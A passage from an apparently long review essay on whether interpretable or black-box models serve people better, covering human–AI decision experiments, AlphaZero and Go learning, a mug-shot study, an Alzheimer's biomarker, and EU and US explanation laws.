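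Part of that gain may have come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, raising its accuracy from 75% to 80%. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all the versions were equally right or wrong, participants' accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% without, and the difference was not significant. They did find a benefit when they used all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct.

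However, the reasoning didn't clearly help radiologists resist mistakes. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed GPT-4 about 30% of the time whether or not they saw step-by-step reasoning. When they saw the list of five diagnoses and the first was wrong, they adopted it 80% of the time. The list seems to have made its first item more persuasive, even though listing alternatives is standard medical practice and should have encouraged doubt.

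Developers can also train explanations based on how they affect people's decisions. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers whether short texts came from a person or an AI model. Language models gave hints about what to look for but no verdict. In the first round, 2,452 people made 21,263 decisions and were right 51.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing, even though the language models were good at the task. The hints tended to list signs of human authorship for both kinds of text. People recognised 61% of the human texts but only 41% of the AI ones.

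The researchers then used these decisions to train a small model to predict how likely a person is to answer correctly after seeing a given text and hint. They trained the language model Qwen 3.6 to write hints that raise this probability. In a new randomised experiment, people with these hints were right 63.8% of the time, 8 to 13 points more than with the alternatives, which included training the model to write explanations that people like. On a second task, identifying a political speaker's party, accuracy was 61.7%, more than 10 points higher than with ordinary prompting.

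This training does not reward hints for describing how the model works. The hints help because they direct people to useful evidence in the text, which people can check for themselves. This limits the argument of Babic and colleagues, since an unfaithful explanation can still improve a decision. It also means that better decisions are not evidence that people understand the model. A developer who rewarded wrong answers could presumably use the same method to mislead people.

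### Why adding a person can lower accuracy

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

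The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. In classifying bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to trust advice about it. As AI systems improve, more tasks will be like the hotel reviews, where the AI does better without a person.

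Showing people an explanation made no significant difference on average, but most of the experiments gave them little chance to learn how useful the explanations were. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that a typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. When people saw explanations without feedback, they and the model together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). They tended to do better than that when people also got feedback (*g* = 0.30, though plausible values ranged from −0.18 to 0.48).

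This would make sense, because a person who learns the right answer after each case can find out which explanations go with reliable advice. But the evidence is thin. Only 24 of the 370 measured effects came from people who had both, and no study varied feedback at random, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Feedback also isn't always enough, since Shu's volunteers learned the right answer after every text and still did no better than chance with the ordinary hints.

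### Whether a less accurate model can give patients better care

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that an interpretable system can be better for patients even if it is less accurate. Alex London had called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", and they replied that a blanket preference for accuracy could be one too. If doctors distrust black boxes and ignore their diagnoses, the extra accuracy doesn't help patients, even if the distrust is unreasonable. They also draw on research into algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice despite its good record. This tendency is stronger when people find the program opaque.

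An interpretable model can lead to better decisions than a more accurate black box if people follow its advice often enough. Suppose doctors alone are right 75% of the time, a black box 90% and an interpretable model 87%, and that doctors choose which advice to follow without regard to whether it is right. If they follow the black box in 60% of cases, their accuracy is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 75 = 84%. If they follow the interpretable model in 85% of cases, their accuracy is just over 85%. They have to follow the interpretable model in more than 75% of cases to exceed 84%. If they follow both models equally often, they are more accurate with the black box.

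The experiments support the premise that accuracy alone doesn't determine the outcome. People in the hotel review task had a system that was right 73% of the time, but they were right only 69% of the time. The premise that people make better use of models they can read has much less support. Participants in the apartment experiments followed the clear model no more closely than the black box, and Tapestry's staff followed the readable model less than the black box. Neither group were doctors, who may behave differently. None of these experiments compared a less accurate interpretable model with a more accurate black box and measured what happened to patients, so the central claim of Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard remains possible but untested.

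They are more convincing when they refuse to treat a loss of model accuracy as a loss for patients. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) argues that a trade-off between two properties of a model, such as test accuracy and simplicity, need not be a trade-off between the things people value, such as good decisions and fair treatment, though many writers assume that it is. For instance, Babic and colleagues would use an interpretable model to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, even if it were less accurate, and they describe the lost accuracy as something given up for a fair procedure. Fazelpour says one should first ask whether the decisions would be any worse.

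Test accuracy may measure the wrong thing. Some health systems have used a patient's past or expected spending to stand in for medical need, which underestimates the needs of Black patients. A model that predicts spending slightly less well could be better at finding the people who need care. A model's value also depends on who uses it. The bird system was less accurate than people but raised their accuracy by nine points, presumably because it made different mistakes.

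An update that makes a model more accurate can also make its users' decisions worse. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, all of one kind, and doctors have learned to check that kind themselves and catch every mistake. An update reduces the model's mistakes to 8 but scatters them, so the doctors no longer know where to look and miss all 8. A developer might therefore accept a less accurate update because it fits what users already understand about the model.

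Fazelpour applies the same test to interpretability. People want it for trust, safety or better decisions, and a model with few parts may not provide any of these. In one study that Fazelpour cites, people lost trust in a model's predictions when they saw that a simple decision tree had produced them.

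## Cases where people learned something new from a model

People can learn from a model as well as use it to make better decisions. A program that plays chess better than anyone may use ideas that no player has had, and a model that detects a disease may rely on a sign that no doctor knows about. If "potential" includes this knowledge, a model falls short of its potential when nobody learns it, however accurate the model is.

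### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside the network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters. Their method had four steps:

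1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each, they recorded the line of play that AlphaZero's search rated best and some worse lines it had considered.
2. They looked for a list of weights *v* that scores the best line higher than the worse ones at every step, so that *v* · *z*⁺ > *v* · *z*⁻, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's activations in the better and worse lines. They chose the list with the smallest total weight, which sets most entries to zero, and called it a concept.
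3. They checked whether the concept could be taught. An early version of AlphaZero, which seldom found the right moves in positions that used the concept, trained on some of those positions and then tried others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They dropped concepts that patterns in grandmasters' games could account for as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games could. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

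Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts survived. Each grandmaster then solved puzzles based on three or four of these, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen and still have the better game.

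The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples and weren't told what they were, so at least some of AlphaZero's knowledge seems to have reached people without anyone putting it into words. Schut and colleagues described a few of the concepts in the paper but warned that the descriptions might not fully capture them.

The evidence for this is thin, though. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but by a cruder test that counts only rises and falls, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play without the chosen concepts, so the players may just have learned to look for strange moves. Schut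 and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and call the study a proof of concept.

AlphaZero was superhuman before anyone looked for concepts in it, so its strength didn't depend on people understanding it. Understanding it might still add to that strength. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that strengthening a concept inside the network improved its play on puzzles.

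### What Go players learned without opening the network

Go players learned from strong programs without anyone extracting concepts for them. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that broke long-standing Go traditions. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play its most famous move.

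*Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of people's Go moves stayed fairly flat until early 2017, when a free program based on similar methods came out. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years. Younger players gained the most. Shin and colleagues found that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

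The timing suggests that seeing AlphaGo's moves was not enough for people to improve. Anyone could replay its 2016 games against Lee Sedol, but players started to improve only when they had a program they could run themselves. With one, a player can set up any position, see who is ahead and how play should continue, then try a different move and find out what is wrong with it. These studies can't separate the value of this analysis from the value of seeing many more good moves. In either case, players learned from the program's choices and calculations, and nobody had to work out what the network's neurons were doing.

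People's moves have also matched those of such programs much more often since 2017, though that could be mere copying. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites a finding that players tried many more new openings between 2018 and 2021, but an opening new to human play may still come from a program. People also still play much worse than the best programs. No human has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, reached 5,185. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 3,900 would beat it about once in 1,600 games.

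A controlled experiment shows that people can learn from a model's moves alone when the idea behind them is simple. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, had 1,155 people play a game in which they collected points by moving through a network of links. The best strategy was to accept early losses, which opened up links worth 400 points each. A learning program discovered this in less than five minutes of training. Only one of the 600 people in groups without a program discovered it.

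In 15 other groups, the first generation of players included three copies of the program, and later generations were all people. Each person in a later generation picked a player from the previous one, watched and repeated that player's moves, then tried the same problem and saw their own score. They didn't know whether they were watching a person or a program, and got no explanation. People used the winning strategy in every later generation in nine of the 15 groups, and lost it in the other six. Between 30% and 50% of the people in these groups could also state the strategy in words.

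Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery will last among people only if people would be unlikely to make it themselves, can learn it and can see that it works. "Take losses early" meets all three conditions. The researchers contrast it with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which solves problems that people can't but has so far not given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold. People may therefore learn very little from watching a model's output when the rule behind it is complicated.

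### Naming what a model found in photographs of defendants

Judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the person will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a neural network to predict these decisions from the defendant's mug shot alone. Its AUC was only 0.625, but the decisions are hard to predict from any information, and the mug shot accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters of the network's predictions, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes.

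The network was predicting judges' decisions rather than defendants' behaviour, so something about defendants' faces seemed to be influencing the judges. Age, sex, race, skin colour and the traits psychologists had already studied, such as how trustworthy a face looks, explained only 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions.

To find the other features the model was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a second network to generate realistic mug shots. Searching only among the images it could produce, they found pairs of similar faces with very different predictions, such as a 13% chance of detention for one and 41% for the other. People couldn't find these features by looking at real mug shots, because any two faces differ in dozens of irrelevant ways. Changing the pixels directly to raise the prediction didn't work either, because the result no longer looked like a face.

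The researchers showed 50 such pairs to each of 54 people, who guessed which face had the higher prediction and then learned the answer. After 30 pairs, people were right 67% of the time, compared with 51% for real mug shots. When asked to describe the difference, nearly 40% mentioned grooming. The researchers then made new pairs from a model trained on defendants matched for grooming, and this time about 22% mentioned a heavier or fuller face.

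To check these answers, the researchers had other people rate thousands of real mug shots for both features. The ratings correlated with the network's predictions and with the judges' decisions. Well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants were more likely to be released. Detention rates differed between the top and bottom quarters by 5.5 percentage points for grooming and 7 for heavy-facedness. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either pattern. In a separate experiment, volunteers acting as judges were more likely to jail a defendant whose face the researchers had randomly edited to look thinner or less well-groomed. This supports the idea that these features influence decisions, but it doesn't prove that they influenced the real judges.

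The two discoveries and all the previously known features together explain only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. Some of the rest may be noise, since people's grooming ratings of the same photograph agreed only weakly, but much of what the network uses is probably still unidentified.

The network's accuracy didn't depend on this work, which began after training. But the ratings for heavy faces helped predict judges' decisions even after the researchers accounted for the network's own prediction, so once people had a name for the feature, they could measure it better than the network had.

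Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted names for the features their model found because people can apply an idea in a new setting only if they understand it. A list of the defendants a judge will probably jail doesn't help in another court. Someone who knows that grooming affects judges' decisions can ask whether it also affects the police, or give defendants a chance to wash and shave before a hearing. But the procedure can't produce an idea people have no words for, so it would probably have missed some of AlphaZero's concepts.

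### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease in blood

The company Prima Mente built Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, to analyse fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. With a classifier trained on top, it can detect Alzheimer's disease. Researchers already suspected that methylation, a chemical marking on DNA, would differ in people with the disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the two companies found that the model relied mainly on something other than methylation.

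Researchers first confirmed that Pleiades, a model used to detect Alzheimer's disease, represented both the methylation and the length of each DNA fragment. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into learned features and traced which ones affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but nobody had studied it systematically in Alzheimer's disease.

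Goodfire tested the idea with a model that a person can read. The researchers started with 2,478 measurements of fragment length in different regions of the genome and kept 11 that were repeatedly useful when they resampled the training data. That data came from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the 11 measurements and tested it on 25 people from a separate group.

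| Features used | AUC in the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The only independent validation so far used these 25 people, and the companies did the analysis themselves. Goodfire says that tests on larger groups are under way. The intervals overlap so much that fragment length might be no better than methylation. The combined model could not detect Parkinson's disease (its AUC was 0.51), which is some evidence that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. But fragment length might still reflect something other than the disease, such as how staff collected the blood, and Goodfire acknowledges that examining a model can't settle this. Only laboratory work can show whether the disease changes the fragments.

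Pleiades performed well before anyone examined how it worked, so its accuracy did not depend on that analysis. According to Goodfire, which sells this kind of analysis, Prima Mente needed to know what the model relied on so that it could check specific signals in the laboratory and work towards US Food and Drug Administration approval for a test based on the model's predictions.

### What physicists ask of a model

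*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "interpretability" for understanding how a model's structure takes it from input to output, and "explainability" for connecting that structure to what scientists know about the world. Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the strength of gravity, because the form of the equation stays the same. Explaining the law means relating its parts to masses and forces. By these definitions, researchers have partly interpreted Pleiades, but they can't explain it until they know why fragment length should change in Alzheimer's disease.

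Gambhir and colleagues think a scientific discovery requires both interpretation, to check the result, and explanation, to know what the discovery is. But they don't ask this of every model. Simulating a particle collision or the growth of galaxies can take a great deal of computing, so physicists train neural networks to reproduce the results faster. These networks can be black boxes because the original simulation supplies the explanation and physicists can compare the network with it. They still need to know where the network stops being reliable.

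They also acknowledge that a more interpretable model is usually less expressive, meaning it can represent fewer patterns, and that a model built around known physics adapts less easily to new problems. Physicists should therefore choose how much interpretability they want based on the task. For fast simulations, this is close to Weinberger's position, but for discoveries it is nearly the opposite.

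Ludwig and Mullainathan mention a model, trained by Pierson and colleagues in 2021, that predicted patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians could. Nobody has been able to isolate what the model detects, but the result suggests that some of these patients have physical damage that medicine doesn't yet recognise. This is worth knowing even before anyone can describe the damage, so the strict claim that a model nobody can even partly understand has little or no scientific value seems too strong.

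### Correct answers that nobody understands

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026. The signatories, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but said that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

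When mathematicians solved a famous problem by hand, they usually had to develop ideas that others could learn and use elsewhere, so a solution was a good proxy for new understanding. If a program produces a correct proof that nobody can follow, the problem is solved, but mathematicians don't gain new ideas from the proof.

The medallists' declaration followed months of debate. In June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, called for action on the challenges that AI poses for mathematical research. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, called it "a wonderful declaration" (Universiteit Leiden, 2026). At the field's main congress in July, Tao argued that mathematicians need to start asking philosophical questions about their goals and values, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence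 Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

A correct result can also be valuable before anyone understands it, because people can use it straight away. A biologist can work with a protein structure from AlphaFold without knowing how the network arrived at it, and a mathematician who learns that a conjecture is false can stop trying to prove it. A result also gives people something to study. Ludwig and Mullainathan had a network that predicted judges' decisions before they knew that defendants' grooming mattered. If they had allowed only features that already had names, they would have had no unexplained predictions to investigate. Mathematicians can likewise study a long proof and look for a shorter one.

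This case depends on somebody doing the later work. If companies and universities reward only the first solution, fewer people may spend years making it understandable, and the medallists' worry would be justified even if every proof were correct. Requiring programs to produce only proofs that people can follow would be a poor remedy, because it could leave mathematicians with neither the result nor the understanding. Rewarding people who explain proofs would address the problem more directly.

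### The attempts that fail

The chess, courtroom and Alzheimer's studies are weak evidence of how often people learn something new from a model, because researchers who find nothing new usually don't publish. The knee X-ray model is unusual because its predictions were interesting enough to publish without an explanation. Schut and colleagues reported how many candidate concepts they discarded, but nobody has counted how many teams have examined a model and learned nothing from it.

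Selective publication can also make chance results look like discoveries. Suppose 100 teams each test a worthless signal on 25 people, about half of whom have a disease. About one team would get an AUC of 0.78 or better by luck. If only that team published, readers would see its result but not the 99 failures. The Alzheimer's result may still be real, but the risk of selective publication is a good reason to wait for the larger tests.

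Ludwig and Mullainathan leave open when their procedure will work. It requires a model that has found something new, a second network that can display it, and people who can recognise and name it. Researchers could estimate the success rate by announcing in advance which models they plan to examine and publishing every outcome, as medical researchers do when they register trials.

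## What laws require and what people say they prefer

Weinberger objected to requiring explanations because he thought it would force developers to simplify their models. Whether it does depends on what a rule requires, which might be a model that people can follow, an explanation of a single decision, or only documents about how well a system works. The main European and American rules require explanations or documents, not interpretable models.

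### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Companies can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's consent. The person can then ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Legal scholars disagreed for years about whether this phrase creates a right to an explanation. Babic and Cohen (2023) list writers on both sides in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*.

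The EU Court of Justice settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

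The Court held that she had a right to a concise, easily understood explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of a company's calculations does not excuse it from this duty. The Court added that it may be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

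A company with a black-box model can do that by running the model again with different data, such as a higher income. The Court asked for a faithful explanation of one result, which can be possible even when, as the proofs show, no short explanation can completely describe the model. An interpretable model would not be enough on its own either. A bank that sent a customer only the formula of its GAM would probably fail the Court's test.

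The customer's difficulty may have had more to do with secrecy than with complexity. Dun & Bradstreet had refused to say more because it considered the information a trade secret. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the company should give her the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert thought it should also list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. If she could check the model this way, it may have been fairly simple.

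The Court decided that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake. A law requiring interpretable models would not have helped this customer unless Dun & Bradstreet also had to reveal the model.

### The EU AI Act

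The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring, exam marking and sorting job applications as examples. The Commission justifies the law there partly by saying that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision. EU lawmakers therefore knew about black boxes when they wrote the rules and chose to put conditions on them.

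The European Commission's *Article 13* is mostly about documentation. It requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer has to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could make it dangerous or less accurate. The instructions have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". The developer of a black box that gives well-tested probabilities could therefore probably comply by documenting it properly.

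This is somewhat uncertain, because the law's introduction sets a more ambitious aim. According to *Recital 72* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), organisations should be able to understand how a high-risk system works. A recital imposes no duty of its own, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles, so a court might read "sufficiently transparent" strictly.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a system's role in a decision that seriously affects them and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR's, this right also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. A bank could presumably explain that a loan officer refused an application because the model estimated the risk of default at 12% and the bank's limit was 10%. The wording doesn't specify whether the bank would also have to explain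 how the model reached that estimate. If courts decide that it must, banks with black-box models will need post hoc explanations.

Few people can use these provisions yet, because EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. The dates below come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and the AI Act's general timetable.

| Provision | Date it applies |
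|---|---|
| Article 13, for uses such as credit scoring and hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 13, for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| Article 86 | August 2, 2026 (in practice, December 2, 2027) |

Lawmakers kept the date for Article 86 but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. While the change was still a proposal, the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) explained that no system would count as high-risk until those rules applied, so Article 86 would not cover any system before then.

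The delay was partly because Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that developers could follow to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

Systems already in use before the new dates are exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that adopts a black-box credit model now and never significantly redesigns it could therefore remain exempt indefinitely. The GDPR would still apply to any decisions the model made alone.

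### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, addressed complex models in two guidance documents called circulars. When it announced the first, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that the duty applies even when a lender relies on complex algorithms. In the second, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to rely on a stock reason from the checklist in its own sample forms if that reason did not reflect the real one.

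The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from the trade group America's Credit Unions, reports that the CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but both circulars were still on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list in June 2026. The circulars had only explained the CFPB's view of existing law, so the duty to give specific reasons remains. Lenders now have less official guidance on how precise the reasons for a complex model's decision must be.

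This rule comes closer than the others to forbidding some black boxes, because a lender can't lawfully use a model to refuse people unless the lender can work out the actual reasons for each refusal. A lender that can do this may use a model of any complexity.

The reasons for a refusal can be hard to find. Suppose a model approves only people who earn at least $40,000 and owe less than $10,000, and an applicant fails on both counts. Changing only the income or only the debt wouldn't change the decision, so a program that tests one feature at a time would find no reason for the refusal. Anyone reading the same rule as a short decision tree would see both reasons. With a black box, the lender would have to test combinations of features, and 100 features form 4,950 pairs, not counting groups of three or more.

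### Whether after-the-fact reasons serve the law's purpose

The legal scholars Babic and Cohen think that requirements to explain black-box models often fail to achieve what lawmakers want. They argue that post hoc explanations often can't reveal the actual reasons for a decision or help people make plans or judge who is to blame. They call the methods "insincere-by-design" because a second program generates the reasons after the model has produced its decision. Both scholars also contributed to the earlier warning about explanations in health care.

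This criticism applies less to the kind of answer the EU Court of Justice suggested. If a bank has checked that an income $5,000 higher would have led to approval, that statement is true of the model, whoever produced it. It may still be poor advice, because someone who changes jobs to earn the extra $5,000 might be refused again if the model also counts years with the same employer. Several such statements can be true at once, and the bank chooses which to give. It could mention income and leave out an embarrassing change, such as a different postcode.

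Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models where they are suitable, but they say that the most accurate model sometimes can't be made interpretable, and that lawmakers should then choose openly between accuracy and interpretability. Like Weinberger, they believe that interpretability can reduce accuracy. They also doubt the explanations that many people hope will make this choice unnecessary.

### A law requiring interpretable models when they do as well

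*Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril's suggestion that lawmakers could require operators of automated systems to use interpretable models, at least where these perform as well as black boxes. He thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions they can apply in their head, whereas a mysterious black box sells.

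He takes his main argument from Rudin. An explanation of a black box is either always right, in which case the model isn't really a black box, or sometimes wrong, in which case nobody can trust it. This argument works against an explanation that claims to describe the whole model, but less well against an explanation of one decision, which can be correct even if nobody can follow the model.

Companies can make money from interpretable models, though a vendor may find it harder to keep charging for one that customers can copy onto a sheet of paper. Fair, Isaac built a business on scorecards that a loan officer could add up by hand. Lenders paid for the scorecards because they couldn't easily produce them themselves.

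In principle, the proposal does not reduce accuracy, because it applies only when the interpretable model does equally well. Weinberger's argument is therefore not an objection to it. But someone must decide whether two models perform equally well, and that requires a fair comparison.

A developer who wants to sell a black box has little reason to search hard for a good scorecard. The search matters because changing the settings apparently reversed the ranking of two kinds of GAM in Billa's benchmark. A regulator could compare the black box with simpler models itself, but it would need the developer's data and enough skilled staff to build those models. An independent laboratory could do it for a fee, though it might hesitate to disappoint developers if they chose the laboratory.

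Even a fair comparison may not show which model is more accurate. Suppose a black box is right on 81% of 1,000 test cases and a scorecard on 80%, and they disagree on 100 cases. The black box is then right on 55 of those 100 and the scorecard on 45. Two equally accurate models would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. With 10,000 test cases and a split of 550 to 450, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

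In the smaller test, the outcome would depend on who had the legal burden of proof. The developer would have to use the scorecard if it had to show that the black box was better, but could keep the black box if the regulator had to show that it wasn't. Lawmakers would also need to say how large a difference matters, since a one-point gain might be worthwhile in cancer screening but hardly so in choosing which customers receive a catalogue.

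The result can also go out of date. An interpretable model that is more accurate on a small data set may be less accurate than its rival when the data grow, and someone may invent a better method, interpretable or not. Lawmakers would have to decide how often to repeat the test. They would also have to decide whether to compare models by test error or by the quality of the decisions people make with them, because the two measures can rank models differently (the pneumonia model with and without its asthma score, for example).

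The proposal is still workable. Lawmakers could start by publishing a shared test for one narrow field, such as consumer credit, where many organisations do the same task on similar tables of data. Europe's experience with technical standards suggests that agreeing on the test could take years.

### What people say they would choose

Several researchers have asked people how they would weigh interpretability against accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies in which 2,475 members of the public rated how much they cared about being able to understand AI in various uses. Participants valued interpretability however accurate the system was, and considered it more important when the stakes were high or the system allocated something scarce.

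The researchers then made the more interpretable systems less accurate. Participants now prioritized accuracy, especially in the high-stakes situations where they had cared most about interpretability. People apparently want both qualities when a decision is serious, but choose accuracy over interpretability if they can't have both.

A survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries supports the same conclusion. The research company FT Longitude conducted it in June and July 2026. *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 63% would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance. Even if FT Longitude had chosen the executives at random, a sample of this size would have a margin of error of about five or six points. The software companies SAS and Microsoft, which sponsored the research, sell AI to banks and so have an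 interest in bankers' enthusiasm for it, although that doesn't prove they influenced the answers.

The executives' answer was also conditional. They would accept less transparency if the model offered better performance, return or liquidity than an explainable one. Their answer is not evidence that such a model exists, or of how much better it would be.

Nussberger and colleagues likewise had to tell participants that accuracy and interpretability conflicted, because otherwise participants could have chosen both. Their results therefore aren't evidence that the two conflict. Such questions could even spread the belief that they do, if people assume researchers wouldn't ask them to choose without a reason.

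This question didn't ask for any measurements, though executives might know from experience that their black-box models perform better. Only 10% said that AI already made credit or risk decisions on its own at scale in their bank, while 76% expected it to within five years, so many were probably answering from expectation. Executives also said that, on average, a fifth of their bank's AI models operated outside its formal oversight, and only 18% reported fully working procedures for governing AI models. A bank that doesn't keep track of its models would struggle to know what it would lose by using simpler ones.

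The survey provides weak evidence that regulation affects what banks do. When asked what limited autonomous decisions by AI, 77% of the executives named regulatory or compliance concerns, and 79% named distrust of their data. But the regulatory concerns could be about discrimination, privacy or liability as much as about explanations, and a bank that doesn't automate its decisions can still use a black-box model to inform its staff.

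Preferences become useful once someone has measured the difference between two actual models. In the kidney study, for instance, researchers could reasonably ask patients, donors' families and transplant staff whether mostly readable rules are worth the 1.3 points lost, since accuracy figures alone can't settle this. Nussberger's participants have more or less answered that question for cases where the measured difference is zero, since they preferred the system they could understand when it was no less accurate.
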